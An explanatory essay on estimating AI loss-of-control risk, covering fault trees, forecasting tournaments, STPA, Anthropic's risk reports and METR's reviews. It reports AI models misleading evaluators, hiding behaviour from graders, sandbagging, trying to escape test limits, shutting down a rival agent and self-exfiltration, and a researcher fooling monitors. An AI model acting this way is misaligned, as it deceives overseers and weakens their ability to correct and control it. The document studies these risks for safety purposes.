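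Shared causes of failure can be mundane. In March 1975 a fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama burned for seven hours and affected more than 1,600 cables, of which 628 were important to safety. Systems that looked separate on a diagram had their cables in the same place. AI safeguards may have a similar weakness if a developer uses copies of one model to do the work, review it and watch for misbehaviour.

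The bowtie preprint assumes that its barriers fail independently. If the barriers against each threat overlapped as much as possible, so that the strongest failed only when the others did too, the same inputs would give a total of about 38% instead of 12%. That is an extreme case. The preprint also assumes that the six threats never occur together, which raises its total, and the inputs don't determine which of these effects is larger.

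A similar difficulty affects *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026), which divides the risk into three factors: a motive that conflicts with what people want, the capability to do harm, and the ability to evade monitoring. It divides motive further into curiosity beyond what people have authorised, self-preservation, power-seeking, favouritism towards AI, and sycophancy. Measuring each factor separately is more manageable and can help a developer decide what to fix. But a model that is good at evading monitoring may also be good at hiding its motives from the test, so a low motive score would be least reliable when the evasion score is high, which is also when the motive score matters most.

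Multiplication is still valid, because the probability of a sequence always equals the probability of the first step, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on. In the example with a hidden cause, the first step has a 30% chance. If it happens, the system is 90% likely to be deceptive, which raises the chance of the second step to 81%. The remaining steps are each about 90% likely, and the product is again 17.7%. Carlsmith's premises have this form, so the objection doesn't apply to his arithmetic, but it does apply to anyone who fills in his later rows without fully imagining that the earlier ones have come true, which is difficult to imagine.

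A Bayesian network can include the hidden cause, though someone still has to estimate how likely the cause is and how strongly it affects each step. The network also shows how much an early warning should change the estimate. If the steps are independent, seeing the first one happen raises the chance of the full sequence from 0.24% to 0.8%. With the hidden cause, it raises the chance from 17.7% to 59%. People may disagree about whether a minor escape is alarming because they disagree about whether its causes would also make the later steps likely.

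When the team could not settle such a question, Lewis and colleagues preferred realistic upper and lower bounds to a single number. They rejected the one-in-a-trillion figure for the control rods as absurdly low. For loss of control, realistic bounds might be so far apart that a developer and its critics could both accept them. Such bounds would reflect the uncertainty but give little help in deciding whether to release a model.

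### Missing routes, extra steps and loops

A tree includes only the routes that somebody thought of. Carlsmith considers AI systems that seek power and explicitly leaves out other ways AI could cause a catastrophe, so even if his 5% were exactly right, the total risk from AI would be higher. Jackson and colleagues point out that the nuclear methods assume people can broadly identify in advance the ways a system might fail. That is a poor assumption for a language model, which can be given almost any task and whose reasoning its developers can't fully inspect.

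Lewis and colleagues accepted that no tree can be mathematically complete, but thought it was enough to show with reasonable assurance that only small contributions to the risk were missing. According to Bartel, Robert Budnitz, a member of the review group, said forty years later that the reactor study had missed no important accident sequence. This is encouraging for the method, but a reactor has a fixed design and stays in one place. A modeller can add an allowance for unknown routes to an AI tree, but if the listed routes add up to 1% and the allowance is 5%, most of the estimate is a guess that isn't based on the tree.

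Modellers can also leave out ways people avert a disaster. During the Browns Ferry fire, the operators lost many of their normal controls but shut the reactor down safely with emergency repairs. The reactor study could not put a number on such improvisation, so it gave it no credit. That raised its estimate of the risk, though other weaknesses, such as its treatment of shared causes, may have lowered the estimate by as much or more. People might be equally resourceful against an escaped AI system, but a capable system, unlike a fire, might adapt to what they did.

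Another objection is that adding steps makes almost anything look unlikely. A single step with an 80% chance can be divided into four, each with a chance of about 95%. If a cautious modeller gives each one 85% instead, the product falls to 52%. In August 2015 the American forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination for president, roughly the product of six stages at 50% each. Trump won the nomination. One outcome cannot refute a 2% forecast, but a candidate who has survived three stages is usually stronger than he seemed at the start, so the later stages should have been given higher probabilities. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy.

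People can also be biased in the other direction, because they often find a detailed story more convincing than a vague one, even though every added detail makes it less probable. Multiplying the probabilities is a good way to correct this. A modeller can check for both biases by also listing what has to go right and calculating the chance that it all does. Suppose safety requires five things, each 80% likely once the others are in place. The chance that all five hold is 33%, which implies a 67% chance of disaster. If a list of things that must go wrong gives a 5% risk and a list of things that must go right gives 67%, the modeller still doesn't know the risk, but at least one of the lists needs more work.

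Feedback loops are harder to fix. The arrows in a fault tree, an event tree or an ordinary Bayesian network never lead back to where they started, but the causes of gradual loss of control may form loops. Suppose a company gives 10% of its safety checks to AI in the first year. With less practice, its staff get worse at the work, so the company increases AI's share by half each year. By the fifth year AI does about half the checks, and the staff are less able to notice whether it does them well. A modeller who estimated the staff's skill only at the beginning would miss this decline.

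A modeller can unroll a loop by giving the model a separate set of steps for each year, with each year's results feeding into the next. This works if the modeller knows how strong the feedback is, because small errors compound each year. In the example, if the yearly increase were 30% instead of 50%, AI would do 29% of the checks in the fifth year. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) therefore recommends traditional techniques for risks that follow a straight path and others, such as Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis, for risks with feedback and cascading effects. Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis examines how the controls in a system could become unsafe, including when every part works as designed, but it does not produce a probability. Murray and colleagues do not claim that their method works for diffuse risks that build up through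 cascading effects over time. A modeller can at least try to multiply probabilities through the steps of a sudden escape, but a slow handover of decisions may not divide into steps.

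## Asking forecasters for the whole risk at once

People can judge how likely a scenario is even when it doesn't divide into steps. The simplest way to estimate an absolute risk is to describe the outcome to informed people and ask each for one probability and the reasons behind it. Supporters of this method think forecasters should break a problem down in whatever way suits it, instead of filling in somebody else's formula.

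### The exchange over SaferAI's models

SaferAI defended its formula in 2026 on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, where it had posted a summary of its cyber models. One commenter suggested showing experts a new AI model, telling them everything it can do, and asking them for the median yearly damage. He guessed that this would give better estimates than multiplying narrow ones together. Jakub Krys, who replied for SaferAI, called him Fabien, so the commenter is probably Fabien Roger. *Fabien Roger*, a profile by the research training programme MATS, describes Roger as a safety researcher at Anthropic who previously worked at Redwood Research.

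In SaferAI's method, experts mainly get an AI model's benchmark scores. Fabien's first objection was that these scores probably don't show much about the effects of a model like Anthropic's Mythos Preview. An expert who knows more about the model can use that knowledge to answer a direct question. Krys agreed that relying on two benchmarks was probably the method's main limitation, and said some experts had called the test tasks irrelevant to the steps they were judging.

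Fabien's larger objection was that a rigid model leaves out considerations that could each change the answer a great deal. In the hospital example, attacks with AI cost $22.5 million a year. If the attacks are so profitable that gangs double their attempts, the cost is $45 million. If instead the hospitals improve their defences and halve the success rate, it is about $11 million. An expert who estimates the whole year's damage can allow for both of these reactions, which the multiplication leaves out. Fabien also listed government intervention, defenders who use AI to find their own weaknesses, and new attacks that only AI makes possible.

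Krys conceded much of this. He said the models' biggest drawback was probably that they are static, but he was not confident that a direct question would do better, because experts would have to keep far more in mind at once. SaferAI could add links between the factors, but experts would then have to estimate the strength of each link too.

Krys and Fabien disagreed most sharply about the value of consensus. Krys saw easier agreement among experts as an advantage of narrow questions. Fabien called this a bad reason to prefer them. If experts agree on every step but not on the total, they must disagree about how the steps combine, and an organiser who chooses the formula hides that disagreement. Suppose two specialists both give an AI agent a 10% chance of escaping and, if it does, a 20% chance of spreading widely. One expects governments to shut down data centres at that point, and the other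 expects them to hesitate until it is too late. The formula gives both specialists a 2% chance of a wide escape, but their estimates of the risk of permanent loss of control could differ greatly.

Krys replied that experts may also disagree because they are imagining different events. If the question is narrow, they all judge the same scenario, and any remaining disagreement is about the estimate. This argument is strong when the question is about loss of control, because one expert may take the term to mean human extinction and another an agent running on a few stolen servers. But Krys admitted that an organiser might want the experts to imagine different scenarios, because their average would then cover more possibilities. He had no good counterargument, and SaferAI had not tested the idea.

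He also argued that a detailed model shows where the risk comes from, and so what to fix first. Fabien wanted experts to explain their forecasts, with rough calculations if they liked, and these explanations would provide some of this information. Krys thought an explicit model makes disagreements clearer.

Krys cited *Uncertain Judgements*, a textbook on elicitation that refers to three works from 1988, 1994 and 1996 in favour of narrower questions. He noted that these works are old and may not apply to SaferAI's kind of model. They also could not show which method is more accurate for loss of control, because researchers can only score the two methods on questions with known answers. Good answers to narrow questions also cannot make up for a formula that omits something important. Krys accepted that SaferAI might lose the benefit of narrow questions when it combines the answers.

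In notes on Douglas Hubbard's book *The Failure of Risk Management*, Roger suggested that intuition sometimes gets an estimate right even when the person is bad at calculating it explicitly. But he was describing people who cannot turn their intuitions into sensible numbers, which is what they would have to do to answer a direct question.

One compromise is to ask the same experts for both the probability of each step and the whole risk. If the step probabilities multiply to 2% but the experts put the whole risk at 10%, either the formula leaves something out or the experts have not thought through their answers. Krys said that SaferAI would like to check its detailed models against direct estimates, but has lacked the time and money. Estimating one full cyber scenario took eight weeks and cost $10,000.

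SaferAI had written in its summary that it planned to apply its method to loss of control later. But in the exchange, Krys agreed that loss of control is very different from the nuclear case and said that SaferAI was taking a "more qualitative" approach to it. That is a sensible response to the missing data, but it means one of the strongest advocates of numerical risk models is not offering one for loss of control for now.

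### The tournament of 2022

Others have asked people to estimate the whole risk directly. The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies how to improve predictions, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. It recruited 80 superforecasters, who had been unusually accurate in earlier tournaments on short-term questions, and 89 experts on AI, nuclear war, biology and other subjects.

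*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in groups of only superforecasters or only experts. Superforecasters and experts debated each other only later. The Institute offered prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030. Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 in time to pay the winner, so the Institute also rewarded participants for predicting their peers' forecasts and for changing other people's minds.

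The median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, this gap was wider in percentage points than the gap for any other danger. Few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants. One participant blamed fatigue, because the two groups met only after months of work, when posting in the discussions was optional.

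The experts were not a random sample of their fields. About 42% of them had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has long worried about AI, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. People who already think extinction is worth discussing may be more willing to spend four months on it, so their 3% estimate may be higher than a typical AI researcher's.

The wording of the question could matter even more. In a separate survey, members of the public estimated extinction risk to be about a million times lower when the Institute asked for odds, such as 1 in 1,000, instead of percentages. An employee of the Institute thought that superforecasters and experts would be less affected, because superforecasters are used to probabilities and most of the experts already had a considered view. That is plausible, but the gap between 0.38% and 3% is only a factor of eight, so a much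 smaller effect could still exceed it.

The way an organiser combines the answers matters too. For extinction from AI by 2030, the superforecasters' median was 0.0001%, but one of them initially answered 21.9%. With 80 people in the group, that answer alone would make the average at least

$$\frac{21.9\%}{80} \approx 0.27\%,$$

more than 2,000 times the median. The median is a fair summary of what a typical member thinks. Whether it is the best estimate of the risk depends on whether the outlier knows something that the others don't.

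The tournament also allows a rough comparison of direct and stepwise estimates from the same people. The superforecasters had predicted the cost of computing hardware, spending on AI and the efficiency of algorithms. The Institute put these predictions into a model by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, which estimates when developers will have enough computing power for transformative AI, and got a probability of about 35% by 2070. The Institute also asked the superforecasters directly about transformative AI, which it defined as AI that makes the world economy grow by more than 15% in a year. Their median answer was 3.75%.

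The two figures differ by a factor of nine. Fabien could say that the superforecasters were allowing for obstacles that the model omits, such as regulation or a shortage of data. A defender of explicit models could say that the superforecasters had not noticed what their predictions implied. It is hard to tell which is right, because the estimate of how much computing power such AI needs was Cotra's, and a superforecaster might reject it.

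Direct estimates are sometimes higher than stepwise ones. In *Existential risk from AI survey results*, a survey of people working on AI risk, the direct estimates were notably higher than Carlsmith's stepwise estimate of 5%. But his figure covers only power-seeking AI before 2070, so the estimates are only roughly comparable.

### Asking sceptics and worriers to find their disagreement

The Institute next ran a smaller, more intensive adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. The concerned group, all experts, put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%. The sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. Together they looked for questions that could be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their views the most.

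Neither side moved much towards the other. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, learning the answer to one of the best questions would on average close only about one percentage point of the 20-point gap. The participants expected to still disagree almost as much in 2030, whatever the answer.

The two groups were much closer on a broader question about the next thousand years. The median sceptic gave a 30% chance, and the median concerned participant 40%, that AI would do severe harm, such as a major fall in population or in human wellbeing. So part of their dispute is about how soon things could go wrong and how completely. Their agreement about the long term doesn't give much help to a developer that has to decide about a release this year.

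AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed many more people, over 2,700 AI researchers in late 2023, but asked much less of each. It asked some of them how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, and their median answer was 5%. It asked others how likely human inability to control advanced AI was to cause the same outcome, and their median was 10%. The second event is a special case of the first, so it cannot be more likely, but the added detail seems to have made it more convincing.

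| Who answered | What they estimated | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| Tournament AI experts, 2022 | The same | 3% |
| Sceptics in the adversarial collaboration | Existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 | 0.12% |
| Concerned participants in the same study | The same | 20% |
| AI researchers, AI Impacts, 2023 | Extinction or similar loss of power caused by AI, no date | 5% |
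| AI researchers, AI Impacts, 2023 | The same, through inability to control AI | 10% |

Only the question in the last row is specifically about loss of control. The tournament figures for extinction would include a war that people started with AI weapons, but not a future in which humans survive without any power. To get the risk of strict loss of control from these figures, a reader would have to subtract the risk of the first and add the risk of the second, and the answers don't include those numbers.

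### Whether the better forecasters are less worried

If one group had predicted AI much better, that would be a reason to trust its view of the risk more. The first test came when 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025), the Institute's summary, gives the probabilities each group had assigned to results that AI later achieved.

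| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups underestimated AI, and the superforecasters did so by more. If the four outcomes were independent, the experts' forecasts would have made the whole set about 65 times as likely as the superforecasters' did:

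$$\frac{21.4}{9.3} \times \frac{25}{7.2} \times \frac{43.5}{20.1} \times \frac{8.6}{2.3} \approx 65$$

But all four depended on how fast language models improved, so they are closer to one surprise than to four. If we count only one of them, the experts did between two and four times better.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an earlier experiment with a similar result. The computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt tracked forecasts of AI benchmark scores from 2021 to 2023. Superforecasters on the platform Hypermind underestimated progress by the widest margins. Steinhardt's predictions and those of the crowd on the forecasting site Metaculus were the best calibrated.

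Over all 38 questions, which also covered energy and weapons, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Both groups were far more accurate than members of the public, but individually they were no more accurate than two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this to the many questions about unlikely events that did not happen. The no-change rule would be useless for loss of control, because it would be right every year until control was lost and so would never warn of it.

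Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, which is a good reason to ask many people. But participants' accuracy on short-term questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risk, so nobody can use these results to choose between 0.38% and 3%.

Other signs of skill don't consistently go with higher or lower estimates of risk. Participants who were best at predicting their peers' answers gave lower estimates of extinction risk, though predicting what other people think is a different skill from predicting what AI will do. Samotsvety, a small group of forecasters with a strong record, put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25%, assuming no other catastrophe came first.

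The lack of correlation is less surprising if an estimate of the risk combines how likely very capable AI is with how likely it is to end in disaster. Benchmark questions test only the first part. When the Institute asked superforecasters to assume that AGI or transformative AI would arrive by 2070, their estimate of extinction risk rose more than fourfold, to somewhat over 1.5%. A superforecaster who took the missed benchmarks as proof that AGI was coming would therefore still be below the experts' 3%, which did not assume AGI. The rest of the gap concerns whether people could control such a system, which scores on a mathematics test cannot show.

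More questions from the tournament will have answers in 2030. One, also about capability, is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends more frequent tournaments on events six to 24 months ahead, with separate records for each type of forecaster. An organiser could include questions about control, such as how many companies will report next year that an agent has broken out of its test environment, or how many days the longest such escape will go unnoticed.

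## Arguing for safety without a total probability

A developer that has to decide about a release this month cannot wait until 2030 to learn which forecasters were right. Many safety engineers would say that the developer doesn't need a total probability. An engineer can certify a lift without combining her measurements into a probability that it will fall. She shows that the cables could hold several times the heaviest load, that brakes grip the rails if the cables break, and that an inspector checks both every year.

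To argue this way about AI, a developer has to find the ways people could lose control of a system, and then show that it has dealt with them.

### Who controls what

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method for finding hazards, comes from the work of Nancy Leveson, a safety engineering professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. She starts from the idea that accidents happen when the controls on a system no longer keep it within safe limits, even if no part has broken. An STPA analyst looks at the people and machines that give orders and asks how each order could go wrong, rather than following one event to its outcomes as an event tree does.

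Suppose an AI company uses a coding agent to write much of its software, including some of the software that monitors its AI agents.

1. **Losses.** The analyst lists the outcomes that nobody wants. One is that the staff can no longer stop or correct an AI system.
2. **Hazards.** These are states of the system that lead to a loss if conditions are bad enough. One is that the monitoring software contains code that no person understands.
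3. **The control structure.** The analyst draws a diagram of who gives orders to whom and what information comes back. An engineer gives the agent tasks and approves its changes to the code. The security team can suspend the agent, and managers set the engineer's deadlines. Logs, test results and the agent's own summaries travel back up.
4. **Unsafe control actions.** For each order, the analyst asks what happens if nobody gives it, if somebody gives it when it does harm, if it comes at the wrong time, or if it lasts too long or not long enough.
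5. **Causes.** The analyst works out how each unsafe action could come about.

Two of the orders in this example give eight unsafe actions.

| Type of fault | The engineer approves a change | The security team suspends the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | A repair to the monitoring waits a week for approval | Nobody suspends an agent that is trying out passwords |
| Harmful | The engineer approves a change that switches off some of the logging | The team suspends the agent halfway through an urgent repair |
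| Wrong time | The engineer approves a change before its tests have finished | The team acts after the agent has copied the files |
| Wrong duration | One approval covers everything the agent does that week | The team restores access after an hour, before anyone knows the cause |

The change that switches off logging could come from an agent that wants to avoid monitoring, but it could also have a more ordinary cause. If the agent proposes 100 changes a day and each takes ten minutes to review carefully, the engineer would need almost 17 hours to review them all. So he reads the agent's summaries instead, which are accurate but leave out the logging because nobody asked about it. His managers are pleased with his speed. In this case, nothing has malfunctioned and the agent has no hidden aims. Without estimating a probability, the analyst can still conclude that someone else should review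 any change to the monitoring, and that the agent should propose no more changes than people can read.

In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) used STPA, which is based on Leveson's STAMP theory of accidents, to list general causes of loss of control. They examined each part of the simplest arrangement, in which people operate a system that contains an AI. Their main text describes 16 ways to lose control.

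- Five concern the operators' rules. For example, the operators see that they should shut the system down but don't, because the business depends on it. Or they relax a safeguard after a quiet year that was only luck.
- Six concern the operators' understanding. They may think the system is weaker than it is, or stronger, or they may trust tests in which it behaved well because it recognised them.
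- Four concern the AI system's response to an order. It may have other aims. It may also understand the operators' aims better than they do and refuse an order that would be dangerous.
- One concerns the channel between them, where the AI system claims that the person giving the order is an impostor.

Eleven of the 16 are therefore faults in what the operators do or believe, although deception by the AI contributes to some of them. The proportion doesn't measure how often each occurs, and Barrett and colleagues call their list incomplete. But it suggests that a developer who looks only for a hostile model will miss many problems.

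The evidence that the list works is thin so far. Barrett and colleagues tried it on an imaginary intelligence agency that uses AI agents to find bomb threats in chat messages. They found it straightforward to apply, but they were judging their own method and did not compare it with others. They also left out systems with several interacting agents, systems that improve themselves, and the managers and regulators above the operators. They cite a 2025 study by Simon Mylius, who applied STPA to a coding agent that plants hidden weaknesses in software and found that STPA can identify causes that less structured methods may miss.

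It is an open question whether STPA would work for an AI system far more capable than people, because if nobody can control the system, there is no working control structure to analyse. Barrett and colleagues reply that the analysis could at least show designers that they should not build such a system.

*Engineering a Safer World*, which shares its title with Leveson's book, is an essay by a former risk modeller at the UK's AI Security Institute. It examines whether everyone in the chain, from the company's monitoring team through managers and regulators to the courts and the public, can see what is happening, understand it, decide well and act. Unlike a chemical plant, an AI system can interfere at any of these levels, for instance by falsifying the logs or influencing the politicians who write the rules. The damage can then compound. A company that automates its research employs fewer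 people, which leaves fewer to notice or report a problem and reduces resistance to the next step in automation.

### When AI does the research

Apollo Research's *A Loss of Control Threat Map for AI Research and Development* (2026) focuses on the same setting as the coding agent example. Its main concern is that a company could use a misaligned AI system to build the next one, which would then inherit the misalignment. The map applies to a highly capable system that the company uses for AI research and that is prone to scheming (covertly pursuing goals that its developer did not intend). Apollo does not assume that the system does everything perfectly or escapes detection.

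The map includes only pathways in which the AI carries out the harmful actions, so it leaves out the engineer who approves too many changes from a well-behaved agent. It also doesn't help determine whether a given model is scheming, because it applies only if the model is. A developer could reasonably use Apollo's map for an agent that is working against the company and STPA for everything else that could go wrong around the agent.

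### Claims, evidence and lines of argument

Once a developer has a list of hazards, it can write a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. Britain made operators of offshore oil platforms submit safety cases after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. A safety case starts with a main claim, such as "this agent will not cause a catastrophe when our engineers use it". The developer breaks this into narrower claims that would together make it true, and each of those needs either evidence or still narrower claims.

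According to *Best Practices for Mitigating AI Loss-of-Control Risk*, developers generally draw on three types of argument. Here is how each would apply to the coding agent.

- **It cannot do it.** Testers told the agent to get past the monitoring, gave it every help, and it failed.
- **It would not do it.** Nothing in the agent's training, its tests or its use so far suggests that it would try.
- **It would be stopped.** If the agent did try, the monitoring or the limits on its access would prevent serious harm.

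The argument from inability is the simplest, and METR relied mainly on it when evaluating OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. If it holds, nobody needs to know the model's goals. But it stops holding as models become more capable, and a developer then needs one of the other two arguments. Evidence that a model would not do something is weaker if the model can detect when it is being tested.

For a single hazard, one sound argument is enough, which is this approach's clearest advantage over multiplying probabilities. Suppose one engineer puts the chance that a model is misaligned at 1% and another puts it at 60%. If both agree that the model cannot get past the monitoring, they can still agree to use it.

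OpenAI proposed in September 2026 that developers should make a safety case before continuing a training run. They would catch problems earlier than if they waited for the finished model, but they couldn't test that model yet, so their argument would have to depend more on containment and on how the training has gone so far.

### Anthropic's argument in its own claims

Anthropic published its first argument of this kind in October 2025. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, by Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, concluded that Anthropic's models carried a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of misaligned actions that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. Fabien Roger, who was probably also the critic of SaferAI's formula, co-wrote the report. Anthropic's policy now calls for a Risk Report every three to six months. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*,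 notes that these reports should cover threats, evidence and safeguards, and review past decisions.

The reports divide sabotage into pathways. Anthropic's February 2026 report lists eight. Its update on Claude Mythos Preview left out the last two, probably because Anthropic offered that model only to a limited set of partners, so it had fewer chances to do harm inside other organisations. Both pathways returned with Claude Opus 4.8. Five of the eight illustrate the range.

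| Pathway | What the model would do | What Anthropic's argument relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Diffuse sandbagging | Work slightly below its ability on many safety tasks | Safeguards are likely to limit the harm |
| Self-exfiltration | Copy its weights out of the company and run on its own | Security around the weights, and monitoring |
| Rogue internal deployment | Keep running inside the company without supervision | Monitoring of internal use, and limits on what the model can reach |
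| Sabotage of research at other AI developers | Undermine a customer's work on AI | No general tendency to do this |
| Sabotage of decisions in major governments | Distort officials' advice or analysis | No general tendency to do this |

The August 2026 report brings these threats under one argument. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes eight claims about Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased model, "Model 2", which Anthropic used internally and considered slightly more capable overall:

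1. The models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities.
2. The expected harm from known misalignment is low.
3. Severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere, and that nobody has found, is very unlikely.
4. The expected harm from undiscovered misalignment that appears only in some contexts is low.
5. Safeguards are likely to prevent a catastrophe from known or context-dependent misalignment.
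6. Safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent one from undiscovered misalignment of the pervasive kind.
7. The list of threats is sufficient.
8. The risk from misalignment that someone builds in deliberately is low.

Claim 1 is an argument that the models cannot do it, claims 2 to 4 are mostly arguments that they would not, and claims 5 and 6 are arguments that something would stop them. Covert capabilities are the skills a model would need to work against its developer unnoticed. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Mythos Preview includes among these skills reasoning that people cannot read, keeping secrets, and acting both carefully and decisively.

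In Claim 2, Anthropic accepts that its models misbehave but argues that the misbehaviour it knows about is not the kind that leads to a catastrophe. It had already described Mythos Preview as its best-aligned model so far, while acknowledging that the model sometimes took concerning actions.

Anthropic gives four grounds for claim 3: its experience with earlier models, its experiments with adversarially designed training processes, the way these models were trained, and its assessment of the finished models. It judges that the first and last each make the misalignment "unlikely" and that the other two make it "somewhat unlikely". Together, it judges, the four make it "very unlikely".

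Evidence can add up like this, but only if the grounds are reasonably independent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone starts at even odds and that each ground is three times as likely to turn up if the model is sound as if it is misaligned. If all four are independent, the chance of misalignment falls to

$$\frac{1}{1+3^4} \approx 1.2\%.$$

If the four grounds are really one piece of evidence seen four times, the probability falls only to 1/(1 + 3), or 25%. A model that hides its aims well could pass the final assessment, and its predecessors could have passed theirs in the same way. The grounds therefore overlap, but it is hard to say how much.

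For claim 5, Anthropic treats reversible harms, irreversible harms, diffuse sandbagging and use by customers separately. Its safeguards include reviewing records of the models' work, isolating test environments, reviewing code changes and blocking some actions. Sandbagging is hard to catch with any of these, because no single task has to look suspicious. In the filing for its share sale in October 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that its monitoring does not cover every deployment and may miss subtle or diffuse misbehaviour, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research*. That is in some tension with "likely". But companies list even remote risks in such filings, and monitoring isn't the only way to notice that research is going badly.

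After the claims, Anthropic assesses each pathway and sets out four limitations. The models may have stronger covert capabilities than Anthropic believes, abilities may change suddenly with scale, models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic thinks, and some context-dependent misalignment may be more harmful and harder to find. Anthropic rates the overall risk as "low".

### From "very low" to "low"

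The risk rating had been "very low" since the pilot. In Anthropic's February 2026 sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, it was "very low but not negligible". From Mythos Preview in April onwards, it was "very low, but higher than" for earlier models. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 5*, quotes the same wording for the model Anthropic released on 24 July. Three weeks later, the rating in the August report was "low".

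Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 relied mainly on a comparison with Claude Fable 5. It argued that Opus 5 was no more capable overall and showed no new concerning properties, and that Fable 5's alignment risk was very low. But Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are two configurations of the same model, and the August report raised the rating for Mythos 5. Fable 5 might still deserve the lower rating, since the configurations differ, but the change gave reason to re-examine the argument for Opus 5. Anthropic's "low" rating for Claude Opus 5.5 in September does not necessarily mean it was more dangerous than Opus 5, because the standard of comparison had changed in between.

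The rating rose mostly because of what the models did in tests, according to the Japanese technology site ITmedia, which reported on the August document in 2026. Mythos 5 misled evaluators about the quality of its work and tried to get round the limits of its test environment. In one experiment, several Claude agents shared a workspace and competed for resources, and Mythos 5 shut down a rival. It also hid unwanted behaviour from its graders. ITmedia adds that cybersecurity evaluations raised concern that models might use whatever access they found and make their actions harder to monitor. Testers had designed all these tests to bring out bad behaviour, which is one reason the rating rose by only one step.

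Some of the August changes did not point to worse models. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the document, says that one of the ratings for chemical and biological weapons also went up because Anthropic found a gap that had existed in one of its filters for eleven months. The rating for automated research stayed at "low", but with less confidence, because the best tests had become too easy for the models.

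Risk ratings given in words can contain drafting errors. In June, the summary of the system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 described the alignment risk as "low", while a later section said "very low". Anthropic corrected the summary to "very low" on 25 June, and seven weeks later its new report gave "low" for Mythos 5. Readers could not have told from the rating alone which change reflected new evidence and which corrected an error.

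### Developers as their own judges

A company that writes its own safety case has a stake in the result. It chooses the claims, the tests and the wording of the verdict, and it can also revise the standard. The August report lists an updated threshold for automated AI research among the changes to Anthropic's policy. The report also includes Claude's review of the risk assessment, which can hardly count as independent, especially as the share-sale filing reports that AI systems have misbehaved when assessing other models.

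David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, has doubts too. He resigned in October 2026. In a statement that Mowshowitz reproduces in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, Robinson says the companies are not being nearly careful enough, and that people need to look beyond particular rules and laws to the companies' culture.

The usual defense of having developers write their own safety arguments is that nobody else knows the systems well enough, and that outsiders can check the arguments. METR has checked Anthropic's since the pilot. Its first review (2025) covered both the public and the unredacted drafts, and METR agreed with the conclusion. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), on Opus 4.6, METR found the evidence generally clear but wanted more analysis in places.

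The value of a review depends on what the reviewer can see. METR's two reviews of the August report make a useful comparison.

| | Misalignment section | Automated research section |
|---|---|---|
| Published | 20 October 2026 | 5 November 2026 |
| What METR could see | Only Anthropic's internal version of the report | The private report and extensive other unpublished data |
| Anthropic's rights | Could veto the review or redact any part | Could redact unpublished information |
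| Protection for readers | METR disclosed that Anthropic made no redactions | METR could disclose whether redactions affected its findings |

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* as relatively lightweight. They made minor changes after feedback from Anthropic but kept their conclusions. In a heading in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz says that METR, at around that time, questions the method but affirms that the risk is low.

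METR had better access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), and it disagreed with Anthropic more sharply. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold for automated research.

As well as checking other people's arguments, METR has carried out its own pilot assessment of the risk from misaligned agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, reported in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. For part of this work, a METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic, acting in place of an AI model to test the monitoring. METR (2026) reports that the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort, but that the monitors would have caught the researcher almost at once if they had also covered the researcher's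 notes and brainstorming. METR concluded that current models would find it very hard to do what the researcher did.

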